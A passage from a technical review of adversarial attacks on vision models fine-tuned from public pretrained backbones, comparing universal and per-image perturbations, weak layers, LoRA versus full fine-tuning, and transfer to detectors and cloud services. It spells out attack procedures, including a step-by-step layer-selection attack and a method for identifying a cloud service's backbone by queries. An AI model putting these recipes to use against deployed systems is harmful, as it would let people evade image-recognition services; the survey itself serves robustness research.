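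*Data-Free Adversarial Perturbations for Practical Black-Box Attack* (2020) had also proposed using a public pretrained model to attack networks fine-tuned from it. Its argument is that each class score at the fine-tuned model's output may be roughly a weighted sum of the pretrained model's scores, so disrupting the old scores should disrupt the new ones. Ban and Dong kept Fast Feature Fool's idea of inflating activations but limited it to the layers that fine-tuning changes least, and they added the perturbation to real photographs or noise.

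### Results on ten downstream tasks

Ban and Dong compared their attack with eight others, including three versions of Fast Feature Fool. Their success rate is the total error, so the table also gives the error on clean images. Each figure is an average over ten datasets.

| Backbone | Clean images | Best rival attack | First layer | First two layers | First layer, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
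| ResNet-101 | 12.7% | 59.34% | 66.89% | 71.90% | 72.20% |
| ResNet-50 | 13.6% | 69.28% | 71.16% | 72.64% | 77.80% |
| ViT-B/16 | 12.3% | 77.69% | 94.00% | 94.42% | 95.30% |

The best competing attack was a strengthened version of the 2016 universal perturbation on the ResNets and Fast Feature Fool on the transformer. Random guessing would give an average error of about 96% on these tasks, so the perturbed transformer did hardly better than chance. If we count only images the models classified correctly before the attack, the success rates in the last column become roughly 68%, 74% and 95%.

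The averages hide large differences between tasks. These are the results for ResNet-101, with the noise variant of the attack:

| Task | Clean images | Best rival attack | First layer, with noise | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 10.20% | 94.12% | 94.24% | 99.5% |
| Pets | 9.40% | 66.66% | 94.99% | 97.3% |
| Food | 12.10% | 61.30% | 78.28% | 99.0% |
| Textures | 28.99% | 72.55% | 77.23% | 97.9% |
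| Aircraft | 22.96% | 70.34% | 92.92% | 99.0% |
| Birds | 21.22% | 82.72% | 91.77% | 99.5% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 2.60% | 13.88% | 11.40% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.15% | 61.65% | 14.60% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 15.19% | 20.04% | 76.50% | 99.0% |
| STL10 | 2.67% | 50.13% | 90.05% | 90.0% |

The attack largely failed on SVHN and CIFAR-10, where the model still classified more than 85% of the perturbed images correctly. Small image size can't be the only reason, because CIFAR-100 images are equally small and the error rate there rose to 76.50%. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes, so a smaller disturbance may be enough to cause misclassification. The number of classes can't fully explain the results either, because STL10 has only ten and accuracy there fell to chance. STL10 has a tenth as many labelled training images as CIFAR-10, and a model fine-tuned on little data may be less robust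 to unusual activations. Ten datasets are too few to separate these influences.

Longer fine-tuning did not protect the model on STL10. After five passes through the training data, it classified 95.38% of clean images and 55.02% of perturbed ones correctly. By the nineteenth pass, its accuracy had risen to 97.01% on clean images but fallen to 28.96% on perturbed ones. If further training changed the weights enough to weaken the attack, we would expect accuracy on perturbed images to rise.

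The exact rates are less certain because Ban and Dong ran each attack only once and tested every pattern at four points during its optimisation, from 1,000 to 60,000 rounds, reporting only the best result. An attacker who can't test the downstream model wouldn't know which of the four to use. The rival attacks had the same advantage, so choosing the best result probably affects the absolute rates more than the ranking.

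*Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (2023) describes a later attack, AdvEncoder, which alters the fine detail of images and needs neither the pretraining data nor the downstream data. Across six ImageNet backbones, with STL10 as the downstream task, it did better overall than Ban and Dong's attack.

### The best layer to attack

Ban and Dong tested whether the first layer is the best target by dividing each network into five parts, from input to output, and making a separate pattern for each. On the ten downstream tasks, the attack worked better the closer the targeted part was to the input, but on ImageNet itself, targeting the middle parts worked best.

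Adding higher layers to the attack didn't help either. On ResNet-50, the pattern made from the first two parts had an average success rate of 72.64%. The rate was 71.68% when Ban and Dong gave the three higher parts the same weight as the first two, and 62.44% when they gave the higher parts 100 times the weight. Attacking the middle layers may disturb the original network most, but fine-tuning changes those layers enough to weaken the effect.

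The same reversal appears when we compare the attack with the 2016 universal perturbation. The figures are for ResNet-101.

| Attack | Success on ImageNet | Average success on downstream tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Universal perturbation (2016 method) | 88.14% | 43.86% |
| First layer, without noise | 37.44% | 66.89% |

An attacker who chose a method by testing on the pretrained model would therefore choose the wrong one. In the second row, the pattern also did far more damage downstream than on the pretrained model, even though fine-tuning barely changes the first layer and the pattern should disturb it about equally in both settings. Either the fine-tuned later layers amplify the disturbance more, or the pattern obscures images from the new tasks more easily than it obscures ImageNet photographs. Either way, the well-preserved first layer is only part of the explanation.

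Ban and Dong attribute the difference between the attacks to what they call gradient alignment. Each photograph used in the optimisation pulls the pattern in some direction, and alignment is the average cosine similarity between the directions for different photographs. It is 1 if the directions are all the same and near 0 if they are unrelated. On ResNet-101 it was 0.61 for the first-layer attack and 0.002 for the 2016 method. They argue that if ImageNet photographs pull the pattern in a similar direction, images from other datasets will probably pull it that way too.

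Their measurements only partly fit this account. The strongest competing attack on ResNet-101 had the lowest alignment, at 0.0008. On the transformer, the first-layer attack had an alignment of 0.139 and a success rate of 94.00%, while SSP, a competing attack that distorts the network's features, had an alignment of 0.128 and a success rate of 53.40%. Alignment may help a pattern carry over to new datasets, but such a small difference in alignment can't account for a gap of about 40 percentage points in success rate.

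### Backbones trained without labels

The pretraining method made a large difference. Ban and Dong also attacked ResNet-50 backbones from the contrastive method MoCo and from CLIP. The noise variant's average success rate was 59.74% on MoCo, compared with 77.80% on SimCLRv2's ResNet-50 and 93.61% on CLIP. Rival attacks also did well on CLIP, where the weakest reached 73.59% and the best 89.06%, so the noise variant's high rate there is less impressive. On MoCo the best rival reached 54.34%.

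None of these five backbones is an ordinary ImageNet classifier, so the experiments do not show how well the attack works on models built from one. It may work less well on them, since Zheng and colleagues later measured an average error of only 34.39% when they tried it on a transformer pretrained with labels.

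## Which layers carry the weakness, and how training changes it

The weakest layer differs between the attacks described so far. Wang and colleagues' layer curves showed in 2018 that imitating another photograph works worst on early layers, while Ban and Dong's universal perturbation works best on the first one. The two attacks have different goals and were tested on models trained in different ways. Later experiments varied some of these conditions and showed that the weakest layer depends on how the backbone learned its features, and that retraining the whole backbone can remove much of the weakness.

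### Pushing features away or pulling them to a target

Feature imitation has to bring an image's features close to those of a particular photograph, which a faint perturbation can rarely do at an early layer. An untargeted attack only has to move the features far enough from their original values to change the model's prediction, and adding a pattern of false edges to the real ones may do this.

The two goals also call for different measures of closeness. Cosine similarity compares only the directions of two lists of numbers. It is 1 for (3, 4) and (6, 8), which point the same way although they are 5 apart, and 0 for (3, 4) and (4, −3), which are at right angles. On CIFAR-10, Lei and colleagues' targeted attack succeeded almost exactly 100% of the time on all six backbones tested when it used straight-line distance. When they replaced this with cosine similarity, the success rate was 100%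 on three backbones, 11% on one and 0% on the other two. An image can match the target's direction and still be too far away to get the target's label. For an untargeted attack, a large change of direction can be enough, and several of the attacks below use cosine similarity.

Retraining also affects which layer is best to attack. Imitation worked best at the last frozen layer. Ban and Dong's models had no frozen layers, so their attack had to rely on the layers that fine-tuning changed least.

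The perturbation budgets also differed, but this explains little of the conflict. In Sabour and colleagues' experiments, imitation of an early layer remained poor even when each colour value could change by 25 steps out of 255. The universal perturbation still works with a smaller budget. On MAE-pretrained transformers, it caused errors on 94.74% of images at 10/255 in one set of tests, compared with 94% to 95% at 12.75/255 in the original tests.

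### A search for the weakest layers

The tests at 10/255 come from Zheng and colleagues, who designed an attack that looks for the weakest layers of each backbone. Their attacker has the pretrained transformer and the image to be altered, but not the fine-tuned model. The attack lowers the average cosine similarity between the tokens of the clean image $x$ and those of the altered image $x'$:

$$S_k(x,x') = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\cos\big(f^k(x)_t,\ f^k(x')_t\big)$$

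Here $f^k(x)_t$ is token $t$ after block $k$, and $|T|$ is the number of tokens. A value of 1 means every token still points in its original direction.

One could instead join all the tokens into a single list of 151,296 numbers and compute one similarity. Zheng and colleagues avoid this because similarities between such long lists tend to converge to the same value. Averaging the similarities of individual tokens also gives tokens with small magnitudes as much weight as those with large ones. Suppose an attack leaves the token (10, 0) alone and turns (1, 0) into (−1, 0). The two tokens' similarities are 1 and −1, which average to 0. Joining the tokens first gives a similarity of 0.98, which barely reflects the reversal. In practice, averaging helped only slightly.

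For a transformer with 12 blocks, the attack works as follows:

1. Add random noise within the budget and take three steps of PGD to lower the similarity at the first block.
2. If the similarity falls below 0.25, which corresponds to an angle of about 76 degrees, stop and use this image.
3. Otherwise, start again from the clean image with fresh noise and attack blocks 4 to 12 together, lowering the sum of their similarities.
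4. Rank these nine blocks and pick the four with the lowest similarity.
5. Start again and attack only those four.

Attacking the nine blocks together ranks them in much the same order as attacking them one by one. With 20 PGD steps for each attack on the later blocks, the whole procedure takes at most 43 steps, compared with 180 for nine separate attacks.

The attacker needs a sign that a perturbation will work on a model they can't see. When Zheng and colleagues attacked different layers and tested the images on models fine-tuned for CIFAR-10, the error rate rose as the similarity fell, whichever layer they had attacked. An attacker can therefore compare layers using only the downloaded backbone. However, the researchers tuned every attack's settings with some help from the downstream models and reported the best results, so someone attacking an unknown model might do somewhat worse.

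They also tried enlarging the activations, as the universal attack does, but with a separate perturbation for each image. This worked less well than the other objectives they tested. Enlarging activations may suit a universal perturbation better because the attacker doesn't need to know what each photograph contains.

### How pretraining moves the weak spot

Zheng and colleagues ran the search on three vision transformers of the same size, all pretrained on ImageNet. The first was a masked autoencoder (MAE). The second was trained with DINO, in which a student network learns without labels to match the output of a teacher network. The third, AugReg, was trained with supervision on ImageNet's labels.

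The similarity fell furthest in blocks 1 to 3 for MAE, 7 to 9 for DINO, and 11 and 12 for AugReg. The table shows the effect on fully fine-tuned models as the total error averaged over ten classification datasets, with the error on clean images for comparison.

| Attack | MAE | DINO | AugReg |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 17.6% | 11.7% | 13.4% |
| Universal perturbation, first layer | 94.74% | 23.02% | 34.39% |
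| Separate perturbations, block 8 | 71.41% | 82.47% | 93.60% |
| Separate perturbations, chosen blocks | 94.77% | 88.13% | 96.44% |

The first-layer universal attack was highly effective against MAE but weak against the other two backbones. On DINO, it made the models misclassify only about 13% of the images they would otherwise have classified correctly.

Unlike the layer-choosing attack, the universal attack always targets the first layer and uses the same pattern for every image. NRDM, an older method that attacks block 8 with a separate perturbation for each image, helps separate the effects of these two differences. On MAE, the choice of layer accounted for nearly all the difference in results. Separate perturbations did no better than one universal pattern when both attacks could use the first layer, and they did much worse at block 8. On AugReg, separate perturbations at block 8 caused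 errors on 93.60% of images, and choosing the blocks added less than three points. The choice of layer still mattered on AugReg, because middle layers were a better target than shallow ones even when each image had its own perturbation.

The weak spot in AugReg's late layers is less certain than the one in MAE's early layers. Blocks 11 and 12 had the lowest similarity on CIFAR-10 images, but when Zheng and colleagues attacked one layer at a time and averaged the results over ten datasets, attacking a middle layer worked best. Fine-tuning generally changes late layers more, so a perturbation that strongly disturbs them in the pretrained network may lose more of its effect in the fine-tuned model. Low similarity in the backbone is therefore a useful but inexact guide to the best layer to attack.

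The large AugReg transformer was also less vulnerable than the small one. On four datasets, the layer-choosing attack caused errors on 93.07% of images with the small model and 75.25% with the large one. Under the universal attack, the error rate fell from 16.78% to 4.75%, so that attack can have had little effect on the large model.

To explain why pretraining moves the weak spot, Zheng and colleagues suggest that an MAE depends on its shallow features because its later layers gradually reconstruct the picture from them, whereas DINO and AugReg learn to group images by their deep features. Park, Kim and colleagues (2023) provide some independent evidence in *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?*, which compares masked-image pretraining with contrastive pretraining. They trained a simple classifier on the features of each layer. The masked-image features gave higher accuracy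 than the contrastive ones in the early layers but lower accuracy in the later layers, and their accuracy fell in the last layers.

Park and colleagues also found that the masked-image model relied more on texture and the contrastive model more on shape, and that fine-grained random noise lowered the masked-image model's accuracy much more. Their main examples were SimMIM and MoCo, but they saw similar properties in MAE and DINO. A faint perturbation can alter texture far more easily than shape, so a reliance on texture fits the weakness of MAE's first layer. It doesn't fully explain which layers are weak, because the layers that matter most for recognition need not be the easiest to disturb. DINO, for example, was weakest in the middle rather than at the end.

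The pattern may also be specific to transformers, since contrastive pretraining evidently doesn't protect the first layer of every architecture. When Ban and Dong attacked contrastively pretrained convolutional networks, their first-layer perturbation still raised the average error to between 72% and 78%.

### What LoRA and AdaptFormer leave in place

Zheng and colleagues then repeated the attacks on models adapted with two parameter-efficient methods, LoRA and AdaptFormer. The figures are again total errors averaged over ten datasets.

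| Backbone and attack | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | AdaptFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE, first-layer universal | 94.74% | 95.39% | 95.01% |
| DINO, first-layer universal | 23.02% | 48.65% | 56.65% |
| AugReg, first-layer universal | 34.39% | 45.63% | 47.83% |
| MAE, chosen blocks | 94.77% | 95.57% | 94.90% |
| DINO, chosen blocks | 88.13% | 94.32% | 95.90% |
| AugReg, chosen blocks | 96.44% | 95.78% | 95.15% |

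They conclude that models adapted in this way are more vulnerable than fully fine-tuned ones. On DINO, the error from the universal attack more than doubled, although the error on clean images rose by less than four points. The most extreme case was house numbers (SVHN), where the attack caused errors on 5.38% of images after full fine-tuning and 87.40% after LoRA, close to the 90% expected from guessing. With the layer-choosing attack, only DINO's error rates changed much, and AugReg's fell slightly. An attack that already causes errors on about 95% of images can't cause many more.

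A further test used a backbone trained on perturbed images, which was much harder to attack. The attack again succeeded more often against models adapted with LoRA than against fully fine-tuned ones, by almost ten points.

The arithmetic of LoRA suggests why so much of the weakness remains. LoRA replaces a weight matrix $W$ with

$$W' = W + BA$$

where $W$ stays fixed, and $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices that the developer trains. For tokens of 768 numbers, $W$ has 768 × 768 = 589,824 weights. If $B$ is 768 × 8 and $A$ is 8 × 768, the developer trains 12,288 numbers, about 2% as many. LoRA usually corrects only some of the attention matrices, and everything else in the backbone stays exactly as the attacker downloaded it. AdaptFormer adds modules alongside the original layers, so the original path keeps passing on the disturbed features.

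Zheng and colleagues checked this by running the same images through the pretrained and adapted models and comparing the tokens at block 8. The tokens were more alike after LoRA or AdaptFormer than after full fine-tuning. They were also more alike for attacked images than for clean ones, so fine-tuning had changed how the model represents clean images more than it had changed the effects of the attack.

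### When full fine-tuning stops the attack

In another experiment, full fine-tuning removed most of the weakness. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, pushed an image's final features away from their original direction, also without using the downstream model. They first subtracted the average features of a set of training images, since some backbones' features all point roughly the same way. They tested the attacked images on models trained for ImageNet classification. The table shows the remaining accuracy on Imagenette, a set of ten easy ImageNet classes.

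| Backbone | New last layer only | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.2% | 10.4% | 92.4% |
| MAE | 6.2% | 15.6% | 87.3% |
| MSN | 9.9% | 14.0% | 84.5% |

(DINOv2 is a successor to DINO that learned from a larger collection of images. MSN learns to give a partly hidden image the same features as another view of it.)

LoRA again gave little protection, but the results for full fine-tuning look very different from those of Zheng and colleagues, whose attack left the fully fine-tuned MAE models with an accuracy of about 5%. At least three differences between the experiments could contribute to this:

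- Pulfer and colleagues used fainter perturbations. Their image-quality target of 40 decibels corresponds to a typical change of about 2.55 steps per colour value, whereas Zheng and colleagues allowed up to 10.
- They attacked the final features, which fine-tuning usually changes most. The layer-choosing attack could use MAE's first block.
- They fine-tuned on ImageNet. Most of the ten datasets in the other experiment are far smaller, and less training data may have left the weights closer to their starting values.

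Nobody has varied these one at a time, so their relative importance is unclear. The attack being unfamiliar to the new classification layer is not a sufficient explanation. When Pulfer and colleagues also attacked using the original backbone with its own ImageNet classification layer, the fully fine-tuned models still kept accuracies of 75.7% to 92.0%.

Lei and colleagues' generator also worked against fully fine-tuned models, perhaps because the new task, STL10, was so similar to the CIFAR-10 images used to pretrain the backbones. Chin and colleagues likewise had far more success on dogs, which ImageNet covers in detail, than on flowers. These results suggest that knowing a model was fully fine-tuned isn't enough to predict its vulnerability. How much fine-tuning changed its features is probably a better guide.

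### A comparison of 352 models

Arakelyan and colleagues measured how much an attacker gains from knowing how a developer trained a model. They started with 21 backbones pretrained without labels and trained 352 classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and photographs of pets and flowers. For each combination of backbone and dataset, they added either one or three layers, then trained either the whole network or only the added layers.

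Each classifier then served as a target, with others made from the same backbone as stand-ins. The attacker computes a perturbation using a stand-in's weights and tries the altered image on the target. If the stand-in was trained on another dataset, for example, the drop in success compared with a direct attack on the target indicates how much not knowing the dataset hinders the attacker. The team made about 20,000 such comparisons.

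The attack weakened most when the attacker did not know whether the developer had trained the whole network or only the new layers. Not knowing the dataset had the next largest effect, and not knowing the number of new layers hardly mattered. Attacks using the stand-ins worked almost as well as a direct attack when the target had a frozen backbone, but much less well when the developer had retrained the whole network. In that case, extra information about the training helped little.

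The mode of fine-tuning also affected how uncertain the targets became under attack. Arakelyan and colleagues measured uncertainty with entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many classes. They then calculated the F-statistic, the ratio of the variation between groups of models to the variation within them. For the mode of fine-tuning, it was 0.00 on clean images, where the two kinds of model were equally sure of their answers, and 1,238.7 on attacked ones.

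Their simplest attack needs no stand-in. It uses PGD to maximise $1 - \cos(B(x'), B(x))$, where $B$ gives the backbone's final features. It did better than nearly all the stand-ins, and the team reports that it worked across both modes of fine-tuning. It also beat Square, a black-box attack that tries random changes and keeps those that help. But Square had only 10 queries per image, while Arakelyan and colleagues put the usual requirement at 1,000 to 100,000. The result therefore doesn't show that knowing the backbone is better than having a realistic number of queries.

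The team also argues that knowing the backbone's weights helps an attacker at least as much as knowing everything about the target's training except its final weights. To test this, they trained pairs of models from one ResNet-50 with the same recipe but different batch sizes, and used one model in each pair to attack the other. On average, these attacks did no better than the one made with the backbone alone. But both models in a pair started from the same public weights, so this attacker also had the backbone. It seems safer to conclude only that copying the rest of the recipe adds little once an attacker has the backbone.

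### Whether the early layers cause the weakness

A layer may be a good place to attack without being the reason the model is vulnerable. Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, looked for the cause by retraining one part of a network at a time. They divided VGG and ResNet networks into six modules, from input to output, and proceeded as follows:

1. Train the whole network on clean images.
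2. Choose a cut-off point. Give the modules on one side of it new random weights and freeze those on the other side.
3. Retrain the new modules on perturbed images, made with seven steps of PGD.
4. Attack the complete network with 200 steps of PGD, using its own weights.

On CIFAR-10, retraining the early modules made the networks much more robust, while retraining only the late ones did not. Conversely, when Siddiqui and Breuel started with a robust network and retrained just its first two modules on clean images, the robustness disappeared, but the accuracy on clean images hardly changed. In a layer-by-layer test with ResNet-18, retraining the first layer increased robustness the most, and the benefit levelled off after the first seven layers. They also tried every combination of modules and found none that was robust without the early ones.

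The result was less clear on larger images. Later modules mattered more on Imagenette than on CIFAR-10, and the middle modules were also important on the full ImageNet. Siddiqui and Breuel conclude that retraining the early layers is both necessary and sufficient for robustness, but the ImageNet results support necessity better than sufficiency.

The experiment also gives early layers an advantage. Retraining them improves the input to every later layer, whereas retraining a late layer leaves its input unchanged. If the frozen early layers have already mixed the disturbance with the useful signal, retraining the later ones may not separate them. The results therefore show where retraining is effective, but not necessarily where the fault lies. The limit on late layers still matters for transfer learning, because a developer who freezes the early layers can retrain only the later ones, where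 retraining helped least.

Two other sources support the importance of early layers. *Training Robust Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Noise Propagation* (2019) reports that injecting adversarial noise into the first few hidden layers during training made networks more robust, but that injecting it into more layers did not keep increasing robustness. *DeepProv* (2025) describes a method for repairing trained networks, and reports that repairing a single early layer raised accuracy under attack by about 55 points on average, roughly 85% of the gain from repairing all the layers.

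*Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization* (2020) attributes more of the weakness to the later layers. It compares features from ordinary networks with features from networks trained on perturbed images. The ordinary features were already less robust in the second layer, but not by enough to rule out building a robust model on them. The gap widened in later layers, which could then become the bottleneck.

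A preliminary experiment with linear probes also seems at first to place the weakness in the later layers. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads one concept, such as "yellow" or "sphere", from a layer's activations. Researchers trained probes on a transformer that classified fruit and vegetables, then gradually altered a photograph of a lemon until the model labelled it a tomato. In the last layer, the "ovaloid" probe faded and the "sphere" probe became active, but in the first and middle layers the "sphere" probe did not change. When the target was a banana, which is also yellow, the "yellow" probe stayed the same in every layer they examined.

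The experiment covered only a few images, and the "sphere" probe was less accurate in early layers, so it might have missed a change there. The findings also need not conflict with those of Siddiqui and Breuel, who plotted the activations of a ResNet-50 for clean and attacked images. The two sets of activations already differed after the first block and hardly overlapped after the fourth. An early disturbance can consist of many small shifts that don't correspond to any concept a person would name, and later layers can turn those shifts into a false "sphere". The late change must have an earlier source, since the pixels can affect the last layer only through the layers before it.

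## Whether the attack reaches object detectors and other tasks

Researchers tested nearly all the attacks described so far on classifiers, not object detectors. In 2018, images that fooled ImageNet classifiers had no visible effect on three detectors. Later attacks with larger perturbations did serious damage, especially when they disturbed features instead of labels. However, only one of these detection experiments clearly used a detector built from the same network the attacker had. The others mostly show ordinary transfer between separate networks rather than inherited vulnerability.

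### The failed attacks of 2018

Gurbaxani and Mishra (2018), in *Traits & Transferability of Adversarial Examples against Instance Segmentation & Object Detection*, attacked ImageNet versions of VGG16, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. They used FGSM, Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that moves an image across the nearest class boundary. They then gave the altered images to Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, each with a ResNet-50 backbone, and to Mask R-CNN with a ResNet-101 backbone. In their examples, the boxes and labels look the same with and without the attack. A captioning model built on VGG16 also described the altered images much as it had the originals.

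The evidence consists of example images without mAP scores, so a moderate loss of accuracy could have gone unnoticed. The paper also doesn't report whether the detectors started from the same ImageNet weights as the classifiers under attack.

Gurbaxani and Mishra argue that an object detector breaks up the adversarial perturbation because it crops each object and classifies it at a new size. In one test on a classifier, they altered a photograph of a Labrador until ResNet-50 labelled it "tennis ball" with 75.65% confidence. Removing one line of pixels lowered the confidence to 50.25%, and after slightly more cropping the network labelled it a dog again. Rotating the altered image by one degree also undid the attack.

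The cropping part of this explanation fits the detectors poorly, because Faster R-CNN, like Fast R-CNN, crops the feature map rather than the image, and RetinaNet does not crop at all. Rescaling is more plausible, because detectors usually resize the whole image before it enters the backbone, and resizing blends neighbouring pixels. Pulfer and colleagues acknowledge that their attack, which targets features, does not withstand resizing or flipping either.

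The choice of attack may matter as much. DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner images barely cross a class boundary, and the detector doesn't have that boundary. Wang and colleagues had the same trouble fooling downstream classifiers with Carlini–Wagner images. The Labrador image failed even on another ImageNet classifier, VGG16, which labelled it a golden retriever.

### Flattening a feature map

At the security conference Black Hat Asia in 2019, researchers from Baidu presented an attack on a cloud service for object detection. Wei, Zhang and colleagues, in *The Cost of Learning from the Best*, assumed that the service had been built on a popular public network, and proceeded in three steps:

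1. For each candidate network, alter an image so that the activations in one of the last few layers become as even as possible.
2. Submit these images to the service and watch its confidence scores. A large fall for one candidate, such as from 0.89 to 0.41 for a cat, suggests that the service uses that network.
3. Prepare further images on the chosen network and submit them.

The feature attack evaded the detector for 33% of images with two queries and 86% with 100. An attack aimed at the target object's score reached 16% and 65%, but it used smaller perturbations, so the comparison favours the feature attack. The identification step is also uncertain, because a fall in confidence does not necessarily mean that the service shares the attacker's backbone. Flattening features can disrupt unrelated networks too.

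Two of the presenters tested this more widely in Lu, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction*. Their attack, dispersion reduction, minimises the standard deviation of the values in a feature map:

$$\min_{x'}\ \mathrm{Std}\big(F_k(x')\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

where $F_k(x')$ is the feature map at layer $k$. An earlier version of the paper, *Enhancing Cross-task Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction* (2019), notes that the optimum is a map whose values are all equal. Lu and colleagues compare this to removing the contrast from a photograph until nobody can make out the objects.

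Suppose a layer produces two features with values 3 and 1. One class has weights (2, 0) and another has weights (0, 2), so their scores are 6 and 2. If the attacker brings both features to 2, both scores become 4 and the network can no longer tell the classes apart. In general, for a small amount of flattening, the change in a score $y$ with weights $w$ and features $a$ is

$$\Delta y \propto -\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,a)}{\mathrm{Std}(a)}$$

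The covariance is positive when the large features have the large weights, as they normally do for the correct class, so flattening lowers that class's score. The same holds for any unit that responds to a pattern in the features, including one that predicts boxes. This argument assumes that the flattened features feed a single linear layer, but in practice the attack targets a middle layer with many nonlinear layers after it.

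Lu and colleagues found that the middle layers of VGG-16 were the best ones to attack. The perturbation budget limits how much an attacker can even out the values in the first layers, and the values in the last layers are already fairly even. Ban and Dong's universal attack worked best on the first layer, but the models it targeted were fine-tuned from the network whose layers it attacked.

### Label attacks can also disrupt detectors

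Lu and colleagues used three ImageNet classifiers (VGG-16, Inception-v3 and ResNet-152) to make perturbations, then tested these on five detectors and two segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel. The segmentation score is the mean intersection over union (mIoU), the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the area they cover together, averaged over the classes.

The table uses 5,000 ImageNet photographs. The team counted each model's output on a clean photograph as correct, so every model would score 100 without an attack. Each figure is an average over the three attacked classifiers, with a budget of 16/255. TI-DIM is a strengthened label attack that uses momentum and considers resized and shifted copies of the image.

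| Target model and backbone | PGD, 20 small steps | PGD, 100 larger steps | TI-DIM, 100 steps | Dispersion reduction, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (DarkNet-53) | 41.2 | 26.4 | 19.8 | 19.7 |
| RetinaNet (ResNet-50) | 27.8 | 12.3 | 9.5 | 6.1 |
| SSD (MobileNet) | 26.8 | 12.3 | 10.2 | 6.1 |
| Faster R-CNN (ResNet-50) | 14.2 | 7.3 | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| Mask R-CNN (ResNet-50) | 14.3 | 8.0 | 4.2 | 2.8 |
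| DeepLabv3, segmentation (ResNet-101) | 39.0 | 25.0 | 20.2 | 18.9 |
| FCN, segmentation (ResNet-101) | 31.1 | 20.1 | 18.5 | 15.0 |

Dispersion reduction did the most damage, but ordinary PGD, which is optimized only against ImageNet labels, also ruined the detectors' output. So optimizing against labels can't by itself explain the 2018 failure. PGD continues past the first class boundary, and 16/255 is a large perturbation budget. Strong perturbations also apparently survive at least some rescaling, since the altered images were only 224 or 299 pixels wide and PyTorch's Faster R-CNN enlarges such images by default.

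Dispersion reduction lowered detection scores on COCO and PASCAL VOC images to 12.8 mAP on average, compared with 14.7 for TI-DIM with the same step size and number of steps. The headline average for TI-DIM is 16.7, which makes the gap about twice as large, because it includes runs with TI-DIM's weaker default settings.

None of the target models used one of the three attacked networks as its backbone, so the attack cannot have worked through copied weights. Attacking a network similar in design to the target's backbone didn't help either. Dispersion reduction lowered the score of the ResNet-50 version of Faster R-CNN to 1.3 when run on ResNet-152 and to 1.2 when run on VGG-16. These experiments show that a strong enough perturbation can fool a detector even if the attacker has a different backbone, but they can't show how much more an attacker would gain from having the detector's own.

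The perturbations also affected Google's cloud service in 2019. The team tested 100 images for each of four tasks and again counted the service's output on clean images as correct. Perturbations made on VGG-16 reduced image label accuracy to 23%, the object detection score to 32.9 mAP, explicit-content detection accuracy to 35% and the share of words read correctly to 4.1%. The better of two label attacks left these scores at 39%, 36.5 mAP, 57% and 15.9%, but both of those attacks used 20 steps and a different optimisation method, so this comparison probably overstates the difference too.

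### A detector fine-tuned from the attacked network

Zheng and colleagues tested inheritance more directly. They made perturbations on an MAE-pretrained vision transformer and applied them to two models that had started from it: ViTDet, a detector fine-tuned on COCO, and UPerNet, a segmentation model fine-tuned on the scene dataset ADE20K. AP75 is like AP50 but requires 75% overlap between the predicted and true boxes.

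| Attack | Detection mAP | AP50 | AP75 | Segmentation mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.5 | 72.1 | 56.6 | 48.13 |
| NRDM (separate perturbations) | 45.8 | 66.0 | 49.8 | 23.95 |
| Universal perturbation, first layer | 35.7 | 54.3 | 38.3 | 17.45 |
| Separate perturbations, chosen blocks | 35.6 | 53.9 | 38.0 | 15.54 |

The layer-choosing attack reduced the detector's mAP by 31% and the segmentation score by 68%. The first-layer universal perturbation was almost as effective, as it had been on MAE-based classifiers. It might do less damage to detectors built from DINO or AugReg, since it was much weaker on classifiers built from them.

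AP50 fell by 25% and AP75 by 33%. The larger drop in AP75 suggests that the boxes the detector still found fitted their objects less well, in addition to any missed objects and wrong labels. This fits the expectation that disturbed features can move a box as well as change a class score.

For object detection, the team perturbed only a region of 448 × 448 pixels in the upper-left corner of each image, because detection systems often pad images to a common size and altering the padding would be pointless. This region would cover about 65% of a 640 × 480 photograph, and less if the system had enlarged the photograph first. The attack could still affect the detection of objects outside the region, because attention mixes information across the image, but perturbing the whole image would probably have done more damage. For segmentation, the region was 512 × 512 pixels.

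The limited region may be one reason the detector was less affected than the MAE-based classifiers, which misclassified about 95% of attacked images. COCO's large training set may also have moved the detector's weights further from the pretrained ones. The experiment didn't include a similar detector that started from other weights, so it doesn't show how much of the damage depended on the shared pretrained weights.

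### Transfer between detectors with related backbones

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, had earlier measured how well perturbations made on one finished detector work on another. Their method gives every candidate box a random wrong label. At each step, it finds the boxes that the detector still classifies correctly, then changes the image to raise the score of each box's assigned wrong label and lower the score of its correct one. Because an altered image can cause the detector to propose new boxes, the method attacks about 3,000 candidates per image instead of the usual 300. For segmentation, it treats every pixel as a target.

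These perturbations cut the mAP of the detector whose weights were used to make them, a VGG-16 version of Faster R-CNN, from 69.14% to 5.92%. Shuffling the rows and columns of the perturbation left the score at 68.68%, so the damage came from the pattern and not from the amount of noise. The results on other models varied widely. The table gives mAP for detectors and mIoU for segmentation models. ZF is a small network similar to AlexNet, and the years refer to the PASCAL VOC training sets.

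| Perturbation made on | Model under attack | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZF detector (2007) | ZF detector (2007 and 2012) | 61.07% | 22.15% |
| VGG-16 detector (2007) | VGG-16 detector (2007 and 2012) | 72.07% | 48.05% |
| ZF detector (2007) | VGG-16 detector (2007) | 69.14% | 66.01% |
| VGG-16 segmentation model | VGG-16 detector (2007) | 68.88% | 56.33% |
| VGG-16 detector (2007) | VGG-16 segmentation model | 54.87% | 43.06% |
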